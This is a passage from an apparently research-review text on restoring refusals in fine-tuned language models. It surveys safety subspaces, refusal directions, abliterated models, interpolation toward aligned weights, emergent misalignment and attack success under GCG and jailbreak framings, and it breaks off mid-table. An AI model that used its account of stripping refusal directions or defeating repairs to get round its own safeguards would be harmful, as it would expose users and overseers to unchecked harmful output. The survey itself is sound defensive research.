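A provider is more likely to encounter a model trained on mostly useful data with some harmful examples mixed in. Ponkshe and colleagues tested this case with data that were 20% harmful and otherwise mathematics. They tried to filter out the harm by removing the top alignment directions from the update. As they removed more directions, mathematics scores and harmfulness fell together. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness at about the same rate but lowered mathematics scores more slowly, so it worked better than removing the alignment directions.

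The table published with this test appears, from its caption and rising scores, to show the effect of keeping directions instead of removing them. Its averages still show the two effects moving together. With the top half of the directions kept, the five models retained on average 37% of the gain in mathematics and 38% of the added harm. Individual models varied a good deal. Llama 3.2 1B kept 50% of the gain and 31% of the harm, while Qwen2.5-7B kept 14% and 45%.

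These tests cover only the directions that alignment training changed most, and a safety subspace (a set of directions specific to safety) might lie elsewhere. To look for one, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main directions of different updates with a measure called mode subspace overlap:

MSO = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖²_F / min(k₁, k₂)

The columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are the directions that account for a chosen share of each update, and k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of directions. The result is 0 if the two sets are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. For random directions, it averages max(k₁, k₂)/d, where d is the number of dimensions. In three dimensions, for example, a floor and a wall share one line and score 0.5, which is less than the average of 0.67 for two randomly tilted planes.

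Alignment training and harmful training change safety in opposite directions, so if safety had its own subspace, their updates should overlap more than other pairs do. Every pair overlapped more than expected by chance, but alignment and harmful training were not the closest pair in any layer of any model. In the main comparison, the closest pair was mathematics and harmful training. The narrower safety update overlapped more with the mathematics update than with the harmful one.

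Some of this similarity may arise because the mathematics and harmful runs started from the same weights and used the same training settings. The measure is also poor at detecting small overlaps. If two updates each had 500 main directions and shared one that controlled refusal, that direction would add only 0.002 to the score.

Ponkshe and colleagues checked several other explanations. They repeated the projections on ten separate layers of the smallest Qwen model, and the projections did not separate safety from learning in any of them. A different method of safety training gave the same results. General knowledge and refusals of harmless requests stayed steady throughout, so the projections had not damaged the models generally. They also compared the models' activations on mathematics problems and two sets of harmful prompts. Activations on the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap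 more with each other than with those on the mathematics problems.

Other sceptical papers support this objection. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* reports that the supposed safety regions of a model change with the dataset used to find them. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that even an update that starts out perpendicular to the safety directions will not stay perpendicular, because the curvature of the training loss bends its path toward them. The loss of alignment then grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies the loss by 16. This is a strong argument against relying on perpendicularity during training. Post hoc repair faces a different problem, which is whether the harmful part of a completed update can be removed.

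### Evidence for a separate refusal direction

Removing one direction per layer from a model can destroy its refusals and leave its other abilities almost intact. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people merge new skills into aligned models. To find a safety direction, they took a public "abliterated" copy of each aligned model, from which someone had already removed the refusal direction. They subtracted the copy's weights from the aligned model's and found the top direction of the difference in each layer. They then removed these directions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

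| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | ASR | School mathematics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 20% | 80% | 74% |
| One direction removed | 64% | 79% | 73% |

Ma and colleagues built this direction from a model made to lack refusals, so it is expected to control them. The more informative result is that little else changed. Two tests can't cover everything a model does, but this result is close to what the sceptics' first premise requires.

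*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) may help explain why Ponkshe and colleagues found nothing similar. It reports that pretrained models already have the refusal direction. Their activations point along it when they read harmful requests and much less when they read harmless ones. Safety training seems to connect this signal to refusing. If so, the refusal direction need not be among the largest changes between the pretrained and aligned weights, from which Ponkshe and colleagues took their first set of directions.

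The refusal direction also survives fine-tuning to some extent. With SPECTRA, Chhabra and colleagues used refusal directions from aligned models to strengthen refusals in fine-tuned versions of those models. In the medical Llama model, the aligned model's direction separated harmful from harmless requests less clearly than it had before fine-tuning. The same was true of the fine-tuned model's own direction, so the signal had weakened and not just shifted to a different direction.

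In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that safety training can leave a model's other abilities largely intact. They trained LoRA adapters on jailbreak prompts paired with refusals and used no general data. On one set of jailbreaks, the attack success rate fell from 40.1% to 7.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 18.3% to 0.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. Both models' scores for general knowledge, mathematics and code fell by one point at most, while Mistral-7B lost more than three points in general knowledge. When the researchers trained all of Llama's weights on the same data, its general knowledge score fell from 54.5% to 9.3%, so the result depends heavily on using an adapter.

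They attribute the adapter's small side effects to its directions being largely perpendicular to those of the model's own weights. But a repair needs to be perpendicular to what a user has taught the model, which this does not establish. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) leaves a similar gap. It reports that the weight changes produced by different refusal examples lie in a few shared directions, so one example can stand in for a whole batch. This makes a safety correction easy to find, but useful learning could still depend on the same directions.

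### Whether the two sides conflict

Ponkshe and colleagues don't think these results contradict theirs. They accept that researchers can find directions that strongly affect refusal in a particular model, but they deny that such directions form a stable subspace that is specific to safety and survives further training.

There is a second way to reconcile the findings. A direction whose removal destroys refusals need not be one along which fine-tuning did its damage. Let R be a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, s a refusal direction and Δ_s how far fine-tuning moved the weights along s. For small changes,

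change in R ≈ g_sΔ_s + the effect of the rest of Δ

where g_s measures how strongly R responds to movement along s. Filtering the update sets Δ_s to zero, so it repairs only the damage done along s. Adding a vector γs raises R by γg_s, wherever the damage was done. Suppose, with invented numbers, that g_s is 10, that Δ_s is −0.01 and that R has fallen by 5 in total. Filtering recovers 0.1 of the loss, while adding s with γ = 0.5 recovers all of it.

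Ma and colleagues' repair worked for some updates but not others. Before merging each skill's update, they removed the part that lay along the safety directions. When they merged an abliterated model into Qwen, this filtering cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 46% to 18% and left the mathematics score at 80%. About 99% of that update lay along the safety directions, largely because they had built the directions from the same kind of model. An adapter trained on Alpaca's ordinary instructions was a better test of accidental damage. Only 3.4% of its update lay along the safety directions, yet it raised ASR from 20% to 28%, and ASR was 29% after filtering. Filtering also failed on a model trained to comply with harmful requests, lowering ASR only from 47% to 45%.

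Guo and colleagues measured how sensitive a model's refusals were to small changes in its weights, which gives a clue to where accidental damage happens. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, this sensitivity rose elevenfold in one matrix of the last layer, while the sensitivity of the model's answers to science questions rose by only a fifth. Chhabra and colleagues traced the loss in their medical model to fairly early layers, so the two studies differ on where the damage lies, but in both cases the refusal signal was still present.

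Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) found in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* that the refusal direction can stay nearly in place while a model becomes much less safe. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on three harmless tasks, one after another. The new refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.89 to the original, yet the attack success rate rose from 5.8% to 38.3%. When they mixed refusal examples into the training, the direction moved further from the original, to a similarity of 0.83, but the attack success rate was only 1.2%. Removing the direction from that safer model eliminated only 6% of its refusals, so most of them had come to depend on something else, or on a direction in another layer.

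The objection is therefore strongest against repairs that filter a finished update, especially along the main alignment directions. It is weaker against adding a safety vector, which requires a direction that controls refusals, but the damage doesn't have to lie along that direction. For example, the filtered safety vector of Zhou and colleagues restored refusals and kept the model's accuracy. But such a vector compensates for the damage instead of undoing it, so it may also push the model to refuse harmless requests that fine-tuning had not affected.

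Filtering can also be more selective than the projections that Ponkshe and colleagues tested. Those projections kept or removed everything along a direction, although movement one way along it may make a model safer and movement the other way less safe. *ASCENT* (2026) gives the task update a coefficient for each safety-related direction, positive if the update helps safety and negative if it harms it. It then suppresses only the harmful components, in proportion to their importance for safety. Its guarantee covers only the estimated effect of small changes, but the method doesn't require useful learning to lie outside the safety subspace.

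*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) separates safety from other learning by the inputs a model receives. Its method, GuardSpace, constrains an adapter during training so that it has almost no effect on activations from harmful requests. The adapter can then change answers to ordinary requests without changing refusals, provided the two kinds of request produce different enough activations. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) accepts that safety and general learning are entangled in ordinary weights, and its method rewrites the weights before fine-tuning to separate the two. Neither method repairs a model after fine-tuning, but both suggest that the entanglement can be avoided.

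### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive experiment would start with a range of models fine-tuned with LoRA on harmless personal data, each of which had measurably improved in some way but stopped refusing some harmful requests. The researchers would choose a safety direction using only the aligned model, before seeing any of the fine-tuned ones. They would then try three repairs on each model: filtering its update along that direction, adding the direction as a vector, and interpolating toward the aligned model. Random directions would again serve as a control.

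Researchers would vary the strength of each method, plot retention against ASR on requests not used to find the direction, and measure over-refusal. If a targeted repair kept clearly more of the gain than interpolation at the same ASR and over-refusal, across most users and tasks, safety would be separable enough for practical purposes. If no targeted repair beat interpolation, the sceptics would be right about the directions available so far.

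The choice of users would matter, because whether safety can be separated from other learning could well depend on what the model is taught. Learning a person's favorite films probably has little to do with refusal, but learning to follow that person's instructions without argument may be closely related to it.

Existing studies have used parts of this design. Ponkshe and colleagues included random controls, but they did not compare their projections with interpolation, and their models became unsafe through fine-tuning on deliberately harmful data. Djuhera and colleagues compared SafeMERGE with merging the whole model, but SafeMERGE also benefited from extra safety training.

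### Why interpolation survives the objection

Interpolation doesn't assume that safety is separable from other learning. Moving the weights a short way back toward the aligned model can remove a larger share of the harm than of the new learning, even when every weight affects both, as the blended models of Farn and colleagues suggest.

Some targeted repairs may succeed because of the same effect. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied Safe LoRA to their fine-tuned Llama models, ASR fell from 38.3% to 20.3%, while refusals of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests rose from 11.1% to 43.7%. The aligned model's figures were 5.8% and 72.4%, so both measures moved a little over halfway back to its levels. Simply undoing part of the fine-tuning might have had much the same result.

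## How much personalization survives when refusals return

Interpolation can always bring back the aligned model's refusals, because at λ = 0 the blend is the aligned model. How much of the user's fine-tuning this loses depends on how safe the model has to be. The recovery point, λ*, is the largest λ at which the blended model meets a stated safety threshold, such as an attack success rate (ASR) of at most 5% on a particular list of harmful requests. Retention at the recovery point follows the usual formula, with the blend's score at λ* as the repaired model's score.

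A stricter threshold lowers λ* and usually retention too, so a retention figure means little without its threshold. If the fine-tuned model already passes, λ* is 1 and the model needs no repair. If even the aligned model fails, as Djuhera and colleagues' aligned Qwen-2 would with a 5% threshold, there may be no recovery point.

### Why λ* alone does not give the price

Suppose, for illustration, that refusals return at λ* = 0.6. If personalization is proportional to λ, the user keeps 60% of it. If it follows the parabolic curve from the case for interpolation, 1 − (1 − λ)², the user keeps 84%. A behavior that needs nearly the whole adapter might instead follow λ², which leaves 36%.

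| How personalization fades | Kept at λ* = 0.9 | Kept at λ* = 0.6 | Kept at λ* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly at first, 1 − (1 − λ)² | 99% | 84% | 51% |
| In proportion, λ | 90% | 60% | 30% |
| Quickly at first, λ² | 81% | 36% | 9% |

The rate at which the safety damage fades matters just as much, because it determines λ*. The faster the damage fades relative to personalization, the more personalization survives the repair. The two-direction toy example comparing safety vectors with interpolation assumed that the damage and personalization both shrink in proportion to λ, so halving one also halved the other.

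The value of λ* also depends on the size of the update that training produced. If two runs move the weights in the same direction, but one moves them twice as far, refusals return at the same weights, for example at λ = 0.8 for the smaller update and λ = 0.4 for the larger one. The two repaired models are identical, even though one λ* looks twice as good. Adapters are easier to compare on a plot of personalization against ASR, with one point for each λ, because the size of the update no longer matters.

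### Personality traits at partial strength

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, measured how a personality fades as its fine-tuning is scaled down. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on conversations that showed a high or low level of one Big Five personality trait, using 10,000 conversations for each of the ten combinations. They subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned weights and added the difference back to the original model at 20 strengths from 0.1 to 2.0. They call the original model "pre-trained", but it is the aligned model, so strengths up to 1 interpolate between the aligned and fine-tuned models, while strengths above 1 exaggerate the trait.

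They gave each model 44 questionnaire items as open questions and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. On a sample of 400 answers, its ratings correlated at 0.92 with human judges' ratings. Trait scores had a correlation above 0.9 with strength, which suggests that a personality weakens gradually rather than vanishing at a particular λ.

The correlation doesn't show how much personalization is lost, though. Between 0 and 1, all three curves in the table above correlate with λ at 0.96 or higher, so the result fits keeping 36%, 60% or 84% of a trait at λ = 0.6. The effect may flatten near full strength. Training for low agreeableness took that score from 4.24 to 1.33 at full strength, and no setting up to double strength took it below about 1.1. Such flattening would favor the slow-fading curve, but a scale with a minimum of 1 would produce it anyway. The model's writing did keep changing,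 from professing interest only in people who could help it at full strength to comparing the reader to trash at double strength.

A real user has several traits at once. When Sun and colleagues added vectors for all five traits together, each at a strength between 0.1 and 0.4, the average correlation between strength and score fell to about 0.58. Applying DARE to the vectors before adding them raised it to 0.65. A single adapter trained on one person's data may behave better than five vectors added together, but the user's traits could still fade at different rates.

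All ten trait vectors overlapped considerably, and subtracting them made the model add disclaimers that, as an AI, it has no feelings. Sun and colleagues report that subtracting a vector for a low level of a trait raised the trait's score, but their published scores are all below the aligned model's, whichever vector they subtracted. The overlap may reflect the habit of talking like a person instead of an assistant. If so, moving a personalized model back toward the aligned one would gradually bring back the assistant's manner, and a user who had trained the model to write in their own voice might notice this well before a trait score changed much. Sun and colleagues found that the ability to follow instructions stayed steady as they varied the strength of a single vector, but they did not test refusals.

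### Preferences learned from a few conversations

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, provide evidence about preferences. In their method, LatentPersonal, all users share one LoRA adapter and each user has a short list of numbers, z, which a small network infers from a few past conversations. The update to a weight matrix is

ΔW = B · diag(z) · A

where diag(z) is a matrix with the user's numbers along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each number strengthens or weakens one of the shared adapter's directions. Multiplying z by λ multiplies the whole update by λ, so scaling the user's list is the same as interpolation.

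The experiment used HiCUPID, a benchmark of conversations with personal assistants. Setting the scale to zero greatly reduced personalization, while moderate scaling kept it strong. This fits the slow-fading curve better than the others, which is encouraging for repair if the same holds for adapters that have weakened refusals. The experiment did not measure refusals either.

Part of what survives at moderate strength may not be personal. The shared matrices learn what all users of a benchmark have in common, such as the usual length and form of an answer. In LatentPersonal, a user's own list worked better than another user's or the average one, so some of the gain was individual. But Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* that even adapters trained separately for each user had a great deal in common. In their tests, 32 directions from other people's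 adapters, less than 1% of those available, accounted for between 54% and 68% of the squared size of a new user's update, while random directions accounted for less than 1%.

An overall score could therefore stay high after the part specific to the user has faded. A simple check is to run another user's adapter on this user's prompts at the same λ. Only the difference between the two adapters' scores is evidence of personalization, so retention should be calculated from that difference where there is enough data to measure it.

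The choice of score matters too. Chen and colleagues had a language model rate the content and presentation of answers separately, each from 1 to 10. For users in PRISM, a collection of real people's conversations and feedback, one past conversation raised the presentation score from 4.08 to 5.18 but the content score only from 4.18 to 4.28. The presentation gain is large enough to track through repair, but the content gain is too far below its margin of error for it to be useful to ask how much survives.

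### Role-play and refusals on the same models

Role-play is a hard test of whether personalization and refusals can coexist, because some characters are villains. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each of 95 characters. They scored role-play by how closely a model's wording matched reference answers, partly on general instructions and partly on questions about the character. The average score rose from 19.6 to 27.3 after fine-tuning, while the refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 98.5% to 74.8%.

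They then compared several ways of preserving safety on ten of the characters, using three lists of harmful requests. The methods included Safe LoRA, which edits a finished adapter, and their own method, SaRFT, which works during training. SaRFT picks out the examples that seem riskiest for a given character and penalizes the model for departing from the aligned model's answers on them. The table gives averages over the ten characters for models fine-tuned with LoRA.

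| Model | Measure | Aligned | Fine-tuned | Safe LoRA | SaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Role-play score | 21.5 | 27.6 | 26.7 | 26.4 |
| | Refusal rate (%) | 95.1 | 83.3 | 84.9 | 93.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Role-play score | 18.8 | 26.6 | 26.4 | 25.5 |
| | Refusal rate (%) | 94.3 | 83.0 | 85.1 | 92.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Role-play score | 19.9 | 29.4 | 29.5 | 28.0 |
| | Refusal rate (%) | 98.1 | 85.7 | 89.0 | 97.0 |

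Safe LoRA kept 86% of the role-play gain on Llama and practically all of it on Qwen and Gemma, mostly because it repaired so little. It recovered only 14% of the lost refusals on Llama, 19% on Qwen and 27% on Gemma. Zhao and colleagues tried one setting of Safe LoRA, so their results don't show how much of the role-play gain would have been lost with a correction strong enough to reach a recovery point.

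SaRFT kept between 80% and 86% of the role-play gain and recovered between 87% and 91% of the lost refusals. It can't repair a model that has already been fine-tuned, but it shows that an adapter can retain most of both. If interpolation has to give up half of the role-play gain to restore refusals to the same level, much of that loss comes from the repair method rather than from an unavoidable conflict between role-play and refusals.

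ROSE works while the model is generating text. It compares the probability of each word under the normal prompt with its probability under a prompt that asks for bad behavior, then suppresses words that the second prompt favors. When Zhao and colleagues applied it to Llama models whose weights had all been fine-tuned, it recovered 97% of the lost refusals but kept only 42% of the role-play gain.

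Refusal rates differ widely between characters, which the averages don't show. After fine-tuning, the model playing Freddy Krueger, a murderer in a series of horror films, refused 23.5% of harmful requests. The model playing Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%, and the one playing Stephen Hawking refused 88.9%. These models would have different recovery points, so a single λ for every user would either leave the Krueger model unsafe or weaken the Hawking model's role-play for little benefit. Refusing less may also be part of what makes a villain convincing, in which case the role-play would fade along with the safety damage.

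Word overlap with a reference answer is a poor measure of how well a model imitates a character's voice. RoleBench, the collection of characters and tests that Zhao and colleagues used, has a separate measure of speaking style, but they did not report it. A repaired model could therefore keep the facts of a character's life but lose the way the character talks, and the reported scores might not show it.

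### A side effect that faded before the trained behavior

When a model refuses less after fine-tuning on harmless data, the lost refusals are a side effect of the training the user wanted. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, tested whether side effects fade faster than the behavior the training targeted. They used adapters that show emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad advice also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions.

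Four such adapters were trained for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two on bad medical advice and two on risky financial advice. The trained behavior was bad answers to questions in the adapter's own field, and the side effect was bad answers to general questions, such as what to do when bored. A language model judged the answers, and the score was the share of coherent answers that it rated as misaligned. The aligned models scored zero on both kinds of question.

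Zhou and Rodolà weakened each adapter by mixing it with a second one, trained on an unrelated harmless task and scaled to the same size:

ΔW_mixed = (1 − d) · ΔW_bad + d · ΔW_other

Here d is the second adapter's share. The paper calls this share λ, but in interpolation λ is the share kept, so d = 0.4 corresponds to an interpolation λ of 0.6.

At that dilution, the Qwen medical adapter kept 10% of its broad misalignment and 37% of its trained behavior. At d = 0.1, the gap between the two was only eight points. Across four adapters and seven levels of dilution, the side effect was significantly weaker than the trained behavior in 22 of 28 comparisons and never significantly stronger. In most of the other six, dilution had barely begun or had already removed nearly everything.

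The second adapter doesn't seem to explain the result. Adapters trained for mathematics and for retrieving information gave the same pattern on Llama. Scaling the bad adapter down, which is interpolation, gave a result in the same direction. The gap between how much of the side effect and how much of the trained behavior remained varied. When the second adapter was random noise, the Qwen medical adapter kept 38% of the side effect and 67% of the trained behavior, while the Qwen financial adapter kept 87% and 88%.

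A further experiment suggests why side effects are fragile. Zhou and Rodolà kept a random subset of each adapter's weight changes and zeroed the rest. When they kept 60% of the changes, the trained behavior retained about 30% of its original strength on Qwen and 20% on Llama, while the side effect never exceeded about 10%. The trained behavior seems to be stored more redundantly, so it can survive losing more of the adapter. Keeping the largest changes did far less damage. With only the largest quarter, Qwen kept 86% of the trained behavior and 74% of the side effect, whereas a random quarter preserved neither.

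They also compared several merging methods, using fewer answers per test, and published both scores at each strength. The table shows their results for linear mixing, with λ² for comparison.

| Share of adapter kept (λ) | λ² | Qwen, trained | Qwen, side effect | Llama, trained | Llama, side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 81% | 85% | 85% | 82% | 63% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 70% | 55% | 69% | 44% |
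| 0.75 | 56% | 57% | 36% | 53% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 50% | 34% | 46% | 16% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 28% | 5% | 12% | 7% |

The side effect faded first, but the trained behavior also weakened considerably. Down to λ = 0.7, the trained behavior roughly followed λ², the most pessimistic of the three curves in the invented example, and on Llama it then fell much further. If a user's personalization faded like the trained behavior and refusals returned as the side effect faded, keeping 70% of the adapter would remove between two thirds and five sixths of the damage to refusals, but also about half of the personalization.

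That tradeoff is much worse than in the experiments of Farn and colleagues, whose blends kept nearly all of the gain. The scoring may explain some of the difference. An answer counted as misaligned only if the judge's rating fell below a fixed cutoff, so a steady improvement in the answers could look like a steep drop in the misalignment score. Zhou and Rodolà tried other cutoffs and the side effect still faded first, but this supports the order of fading more than the exact shape of the curves. The second adapter could also have pushed the model toward better answers, or bad advice may be easier to remove than a writing style or a skill.

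Not every ability fades this way. The same study looked at activation oracles, which are adapters trained to answer questions about another model's internal activations. On 23.7% of attempts, an oracle trained on two tasks together extracted a secret word that the other model was hiding, although it had not been trained to do so. Mixtures of two adapters, each trained on one of the tasks, succeeded on at most 12.6% of attempts. When Zhou and Rodolà gradually added back the part of the joint adapter that these mixtures lacked, success rose almost in a straight line, so this ability fades roughly in proportion to how much of that part is removed.

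Dilution also fails if both adapters cause misalignment. An equal mixture of the medical and financial adapters kept 95% of the broad misalignment on Qwen and 92% on Llama, compared with about 1% when the second adapter was harmless. A provider who averages several users' adapters should therefore not expect the average to be safer if all of them have weakened refusals, because the weights have to move toward a model that still refuses.

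### Harmless and harmful training data

These findings are encouraging for someone who fine-tuned a model on their own emails. If the loss of refusals behaves like broad misalignment, it will fade sooner than the style the user trained for, and λ* may be fairly high. But personalization can also have useful side effects. A model trained on a person's restaurant reviews might also get better at recommending films to them. If untaught behavior fades first, this broader understanding of the user may disappear along with the damage. Testing only on restaurant reviews would not reveal this loss, so the user-specific prompts should include some on new subjects.

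For harmful training data, the same order of fading is a problem, because the harm is the behavior the adapter was trained to produce and so lasts longest. At 40% dilution, general questions would have revealed a tenth of the Qwen medical adapter's original misalignment, while more than a third of its bad medical advice remained. A provider who tested only general questions would conclude that the model had recovered and would stop at too high a λ. The test has to include requests from the field of the user's data, even if the provider can't see the data and has to guess the field from what the model is good at.

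Zhou and Rodolà used harmless test questions and did not measure refusals. A model can give dangerous medical advice while still declining to write malware. Fine-tuning also adds broad misalignment, whereas it weakens refusal. If the refusal signal is only outweighed, as Guo and colleagues argue, a modest reduction in λ could plausibly restore refusals. Testing whether this happens before personalization fades would require measuring both on the same blends.

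### Choosing λ

Zhao and colleagues measured personalization and refusals on the same models, but at only one repair strength. Sun and colleagues varied the strength but didn't test refusals. A provider can't determine the repair strength λ* from curves like these and has to find it for each adapter.

This takes three sets of prompts that were not used in training. One contains harmful requests, including some from the user's field. Another contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, to detect over-refusal. The last contains prompts from the user, with answers the user wrote or approved. The provider tests the model on all three sets at a series of strengths, for example from λ = 0 to λ = 1 in steps of 0.1.

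A blend can have an observed ASR below the threshold by luck, so it is safer to require that the upper end of a confidence interval be below the threshold. With a limit of 5% and a test of 300 harmful requests, 15 harmful answers would give an observed ASR of exactly 5%, but the one-sided 95% upper bound is below 5% only if there are 8 or fewer. If none of n requests produces a harmful answer, the upper bound is about 3/n, which is 3% for 100 requests and 1% for 300. A short list therefore can't establish that a model meets a strict threshold, even if the model gives no harmful answers.

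If the provider tests all eleven strengths and keeps the highest one that passes, unsafe blends get several chances to pass by luck. The provider can avoid this by starting at λ = 0, moving up one step at a time and stopping at the first failure. The last strength to pass is the estimate of λ*. This method selects an unsafe blend only if the first unsafe strength in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. It also works when the ASR rises and falls as λ changes, because it never accepts a strength above one that failed. The 5% limit holds only for requests like those on the list.

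At λ*, the provider checks over-refusal and retention. Over-refusal can rise sharply if the aligned model is very cautious. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's aligned Llama model refused most harmless requests that sounded dangerous, so a blend close to it would frustrate many users. If over-refusal is too high or retention too low at λ*, lowering λ further is unlikely to help, and the provider would do better to try a safety vector or a selective repair.

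Retention is the hardest of these to measure for one person. In LatentPersonal's tests, Chen and colleagues held back four conversations for each user and averaged the results over all test users, with at least 200 conversations in total. On HiCUPID, one past conversation raised the content score by 2.38 points, with a margin of error of 0.41. That margin equals 17 percentage points of retention, and it would be much larger for a single user. A sensible compromise is to estimate the retention curve from a group of similar users and measure ASR separately for each adapter, since harmful requests are the same for everyone and testing them doesn't require a user's private data.

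Liu, Qian and Chen (2026), in *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1*, fine-tuned models to solve more reasoning problems at the first attempt. Their purpose was different, but their way of tracking results is useful here. They split every change in accuracy into failures corrected and successes lost, and they never used their final test problems to choose training data or a checkpoint. They also considered scaling a finished adapter, which they point out can only strengthen or weaken what the adapter has already learned.

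Counting gains and losses separately reveals losses that an average hides. On one set of logic problems, their method scored 9.4 points higher than a version trained only on problems the model could already solve. It gained 14.7 points by correcting more failures and lost 5.3 by spoiling more answers that the original model had got right. A provider can do the same count at each λ. For harmful requests, it can count those the blend newly refuses and those it newly answers. For the user's prompts, it can count those on which the fine-tuned model did well and the blend does not. Otherwise, a steady ASR could conceal a new weakness in one kind of request.

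Liu and colleagues also show how hard small differences are to detect. Their method scored higher than ordinary selection of training examples in all six comparisons, but only one difference was statistically clear, even with three training runs and at least 500 test problems for each comparison. Two blends 0.1 apart in λ may be equally hard to tell apart on a few hundred prompts. If both meet the safety threshold and their retention looks the same, the provider loses little by choosing the one with the lower λ, and gains some protection against requests the test left out.

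## Whether restored refusals mean restored safety

Researchers judge most repairs by how many plainly harmful requests the repaired model refuses. That number can rise without the model becoming much safer. The test requests may be easier to refuse than the ones an attacker would send. The model may also have started refusing harmless requests, or it may be too damaged to answer anything properly. It may also cause harm during ordinary tasks, where there is no harmful request to refuse.

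### Attacks that adapt to the model

Ma and colleagues built a benchmark, SkillSafe-Bench, to compare fixed tests with attacks that adapt to the model. They merged three aligned models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) separately with an adapter trained on mathematics and with an update from a public "uncensored" copy of the model that had lost its refusals. Using four merging methods at five strengths, they produced 120 merged models and gave each one 400 harmful requests from the public HarmBench collection. On a smaller set of models, they also ran GCG, the automated search for strings that overcome refusals, for 50 of the requests. They counted an attack as successful only if two classifiers both judged the answer harmful, a rule that matched human judgment on 84% of 100 sampled answers.

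One of the merging methods is interpolation, which adds a fraction λ of the update to the aligned model. The uncensored merges therefore show what happens when a provider moves a model that doesn't refuse requests back toward its aligned version. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on the same 50 requests, both as written and with the GCG attack.

| λ | Qwen, as written | Qwen, GCG | Llama, as written | Llama, GCG |
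|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 66% | 58% | 42% | 34% |
| 0.6 | 52% | 54% | 30% | 34% |
| 0.2 | 30% | 40% | 24% | 30% |
| 0 (aligned) | 24% | 48% | 20% | 22% |

Going all the way back to the aligned Qwen model lowers ASR by 42 points on plain requests but by only 10 points under GCG. With 50 requests, each figure could be off by about 13 points, so the small differences mean little. The GCG figures are also lower bounds, because a real attacker would use whichever version of a request worked, with or without the added string. At λ = 1 they are below the figures for plain requests, presumably because the string sometimes spoils a request that would have worked on its own.

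The aligned Qwen and Llama models had similar attack success rates (ASR) on fixed requests, but they differed under the GCG attack. Across the aligned models and their mathematics merges, GCG raised ASR by an average of 20 points on Qwen and 3 on Llama. When the search ran five times as long, ASR stayed at 12% for one Llama mathematics merge but rose to 40% for its Qwen counterpart.

The highest rates of harmful answers from safe-looking models, between 60% and 76%, come from a simpler test. Ma and colleagues put each request into six well-known jailbreak framings and kept the most compliant answer. The framings don't adapt to the model, and the best one alone worked about as well as all six, so a somewhat harder fixed test would reveal much of what plain requests miss. No single attack is enough, though, because the stronger attack depends on the model. A mathematics merge of Gemma-2-9B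 gave harmful answers to 2% of plain requests, 4% under GCG and 60% with the framings. For Phi-4-mini, GCG was stronger, at 32% against 14% with the framings.

Much of this weakness comes from the aligned models. The framings worked on 64% of requests to the aligned Gemma model, slightly more than on its merge. A repair is meant to restore the aligned model's behavior, and it can do that even if the aligned model is easy to attack. For example, Ma and colleagues' own filtering repair returned an uncensored Qwen merge to about the aligned model's ASR on plain requests. With the framings, ASR was 72% before the repair and 76% after, the same as the aligned model's.

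Sometimes refusals return to the aligned model's level but resistance to attack does not. On an uncensored Mistral merge, the same repair lowered ASR on plain requests from 59% to 48%, matching the aligned model. Under GCG, it lowered ASR only from 68% to 66%, compared with 50% for the aligned model. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested a different attack, which forces the first four tokens of each answer to be something other than a refusal. The attack succeeded on 47.4% of requests to an aligned Llama-3.1 8B model, 78.4% after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, and 63.0% with the paper's restoration method, which recovered about half of the lost resistance.

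The most encouraging evidence is still that SPECTRA almost completely protected two fine-tuned Gemma models against GCG. Chhabra and colleagues also tested it against an attack that manipulates how the model samples its words. SPECTRA cut that attack's success rate from 49% to 16% on the Gemma finance model but left it at 29% on the Llama finance model. They expect that an attacker who adapted to SPECTRA could get around it.

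### Refusal without recognition

Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, asked whether a merged model could both refuse harmful requests and judge how harmful they were. They fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small aligned model, one to sort medical prompts into four levels of harm and the other to refuse jailbreaks. They then merged the copies in equal shares using linear blending, SLERP, TIES and DARE-TIES. TIES discards small changes and, when two updates push a weight in opposite directions, keeps the direction with the larger total change. DARE-TIES also drops changes at random.

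The last column is the refusal rate on jailbreaks minus the refusal rate on harmless prompts. A model that refused at random would score about zero.

| Model | Harm level correct | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 0.3% | 28.7% | 7.1% | 21.6 |
| Trained to classify | 77.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.8 |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 26.2% | 61.8 |
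| Linear merge | 12.7% | 81.1% | 19.0% | 62.1 |
| SLERP merge | 12.9% | 81.2% | 19.5% | 61.7 |
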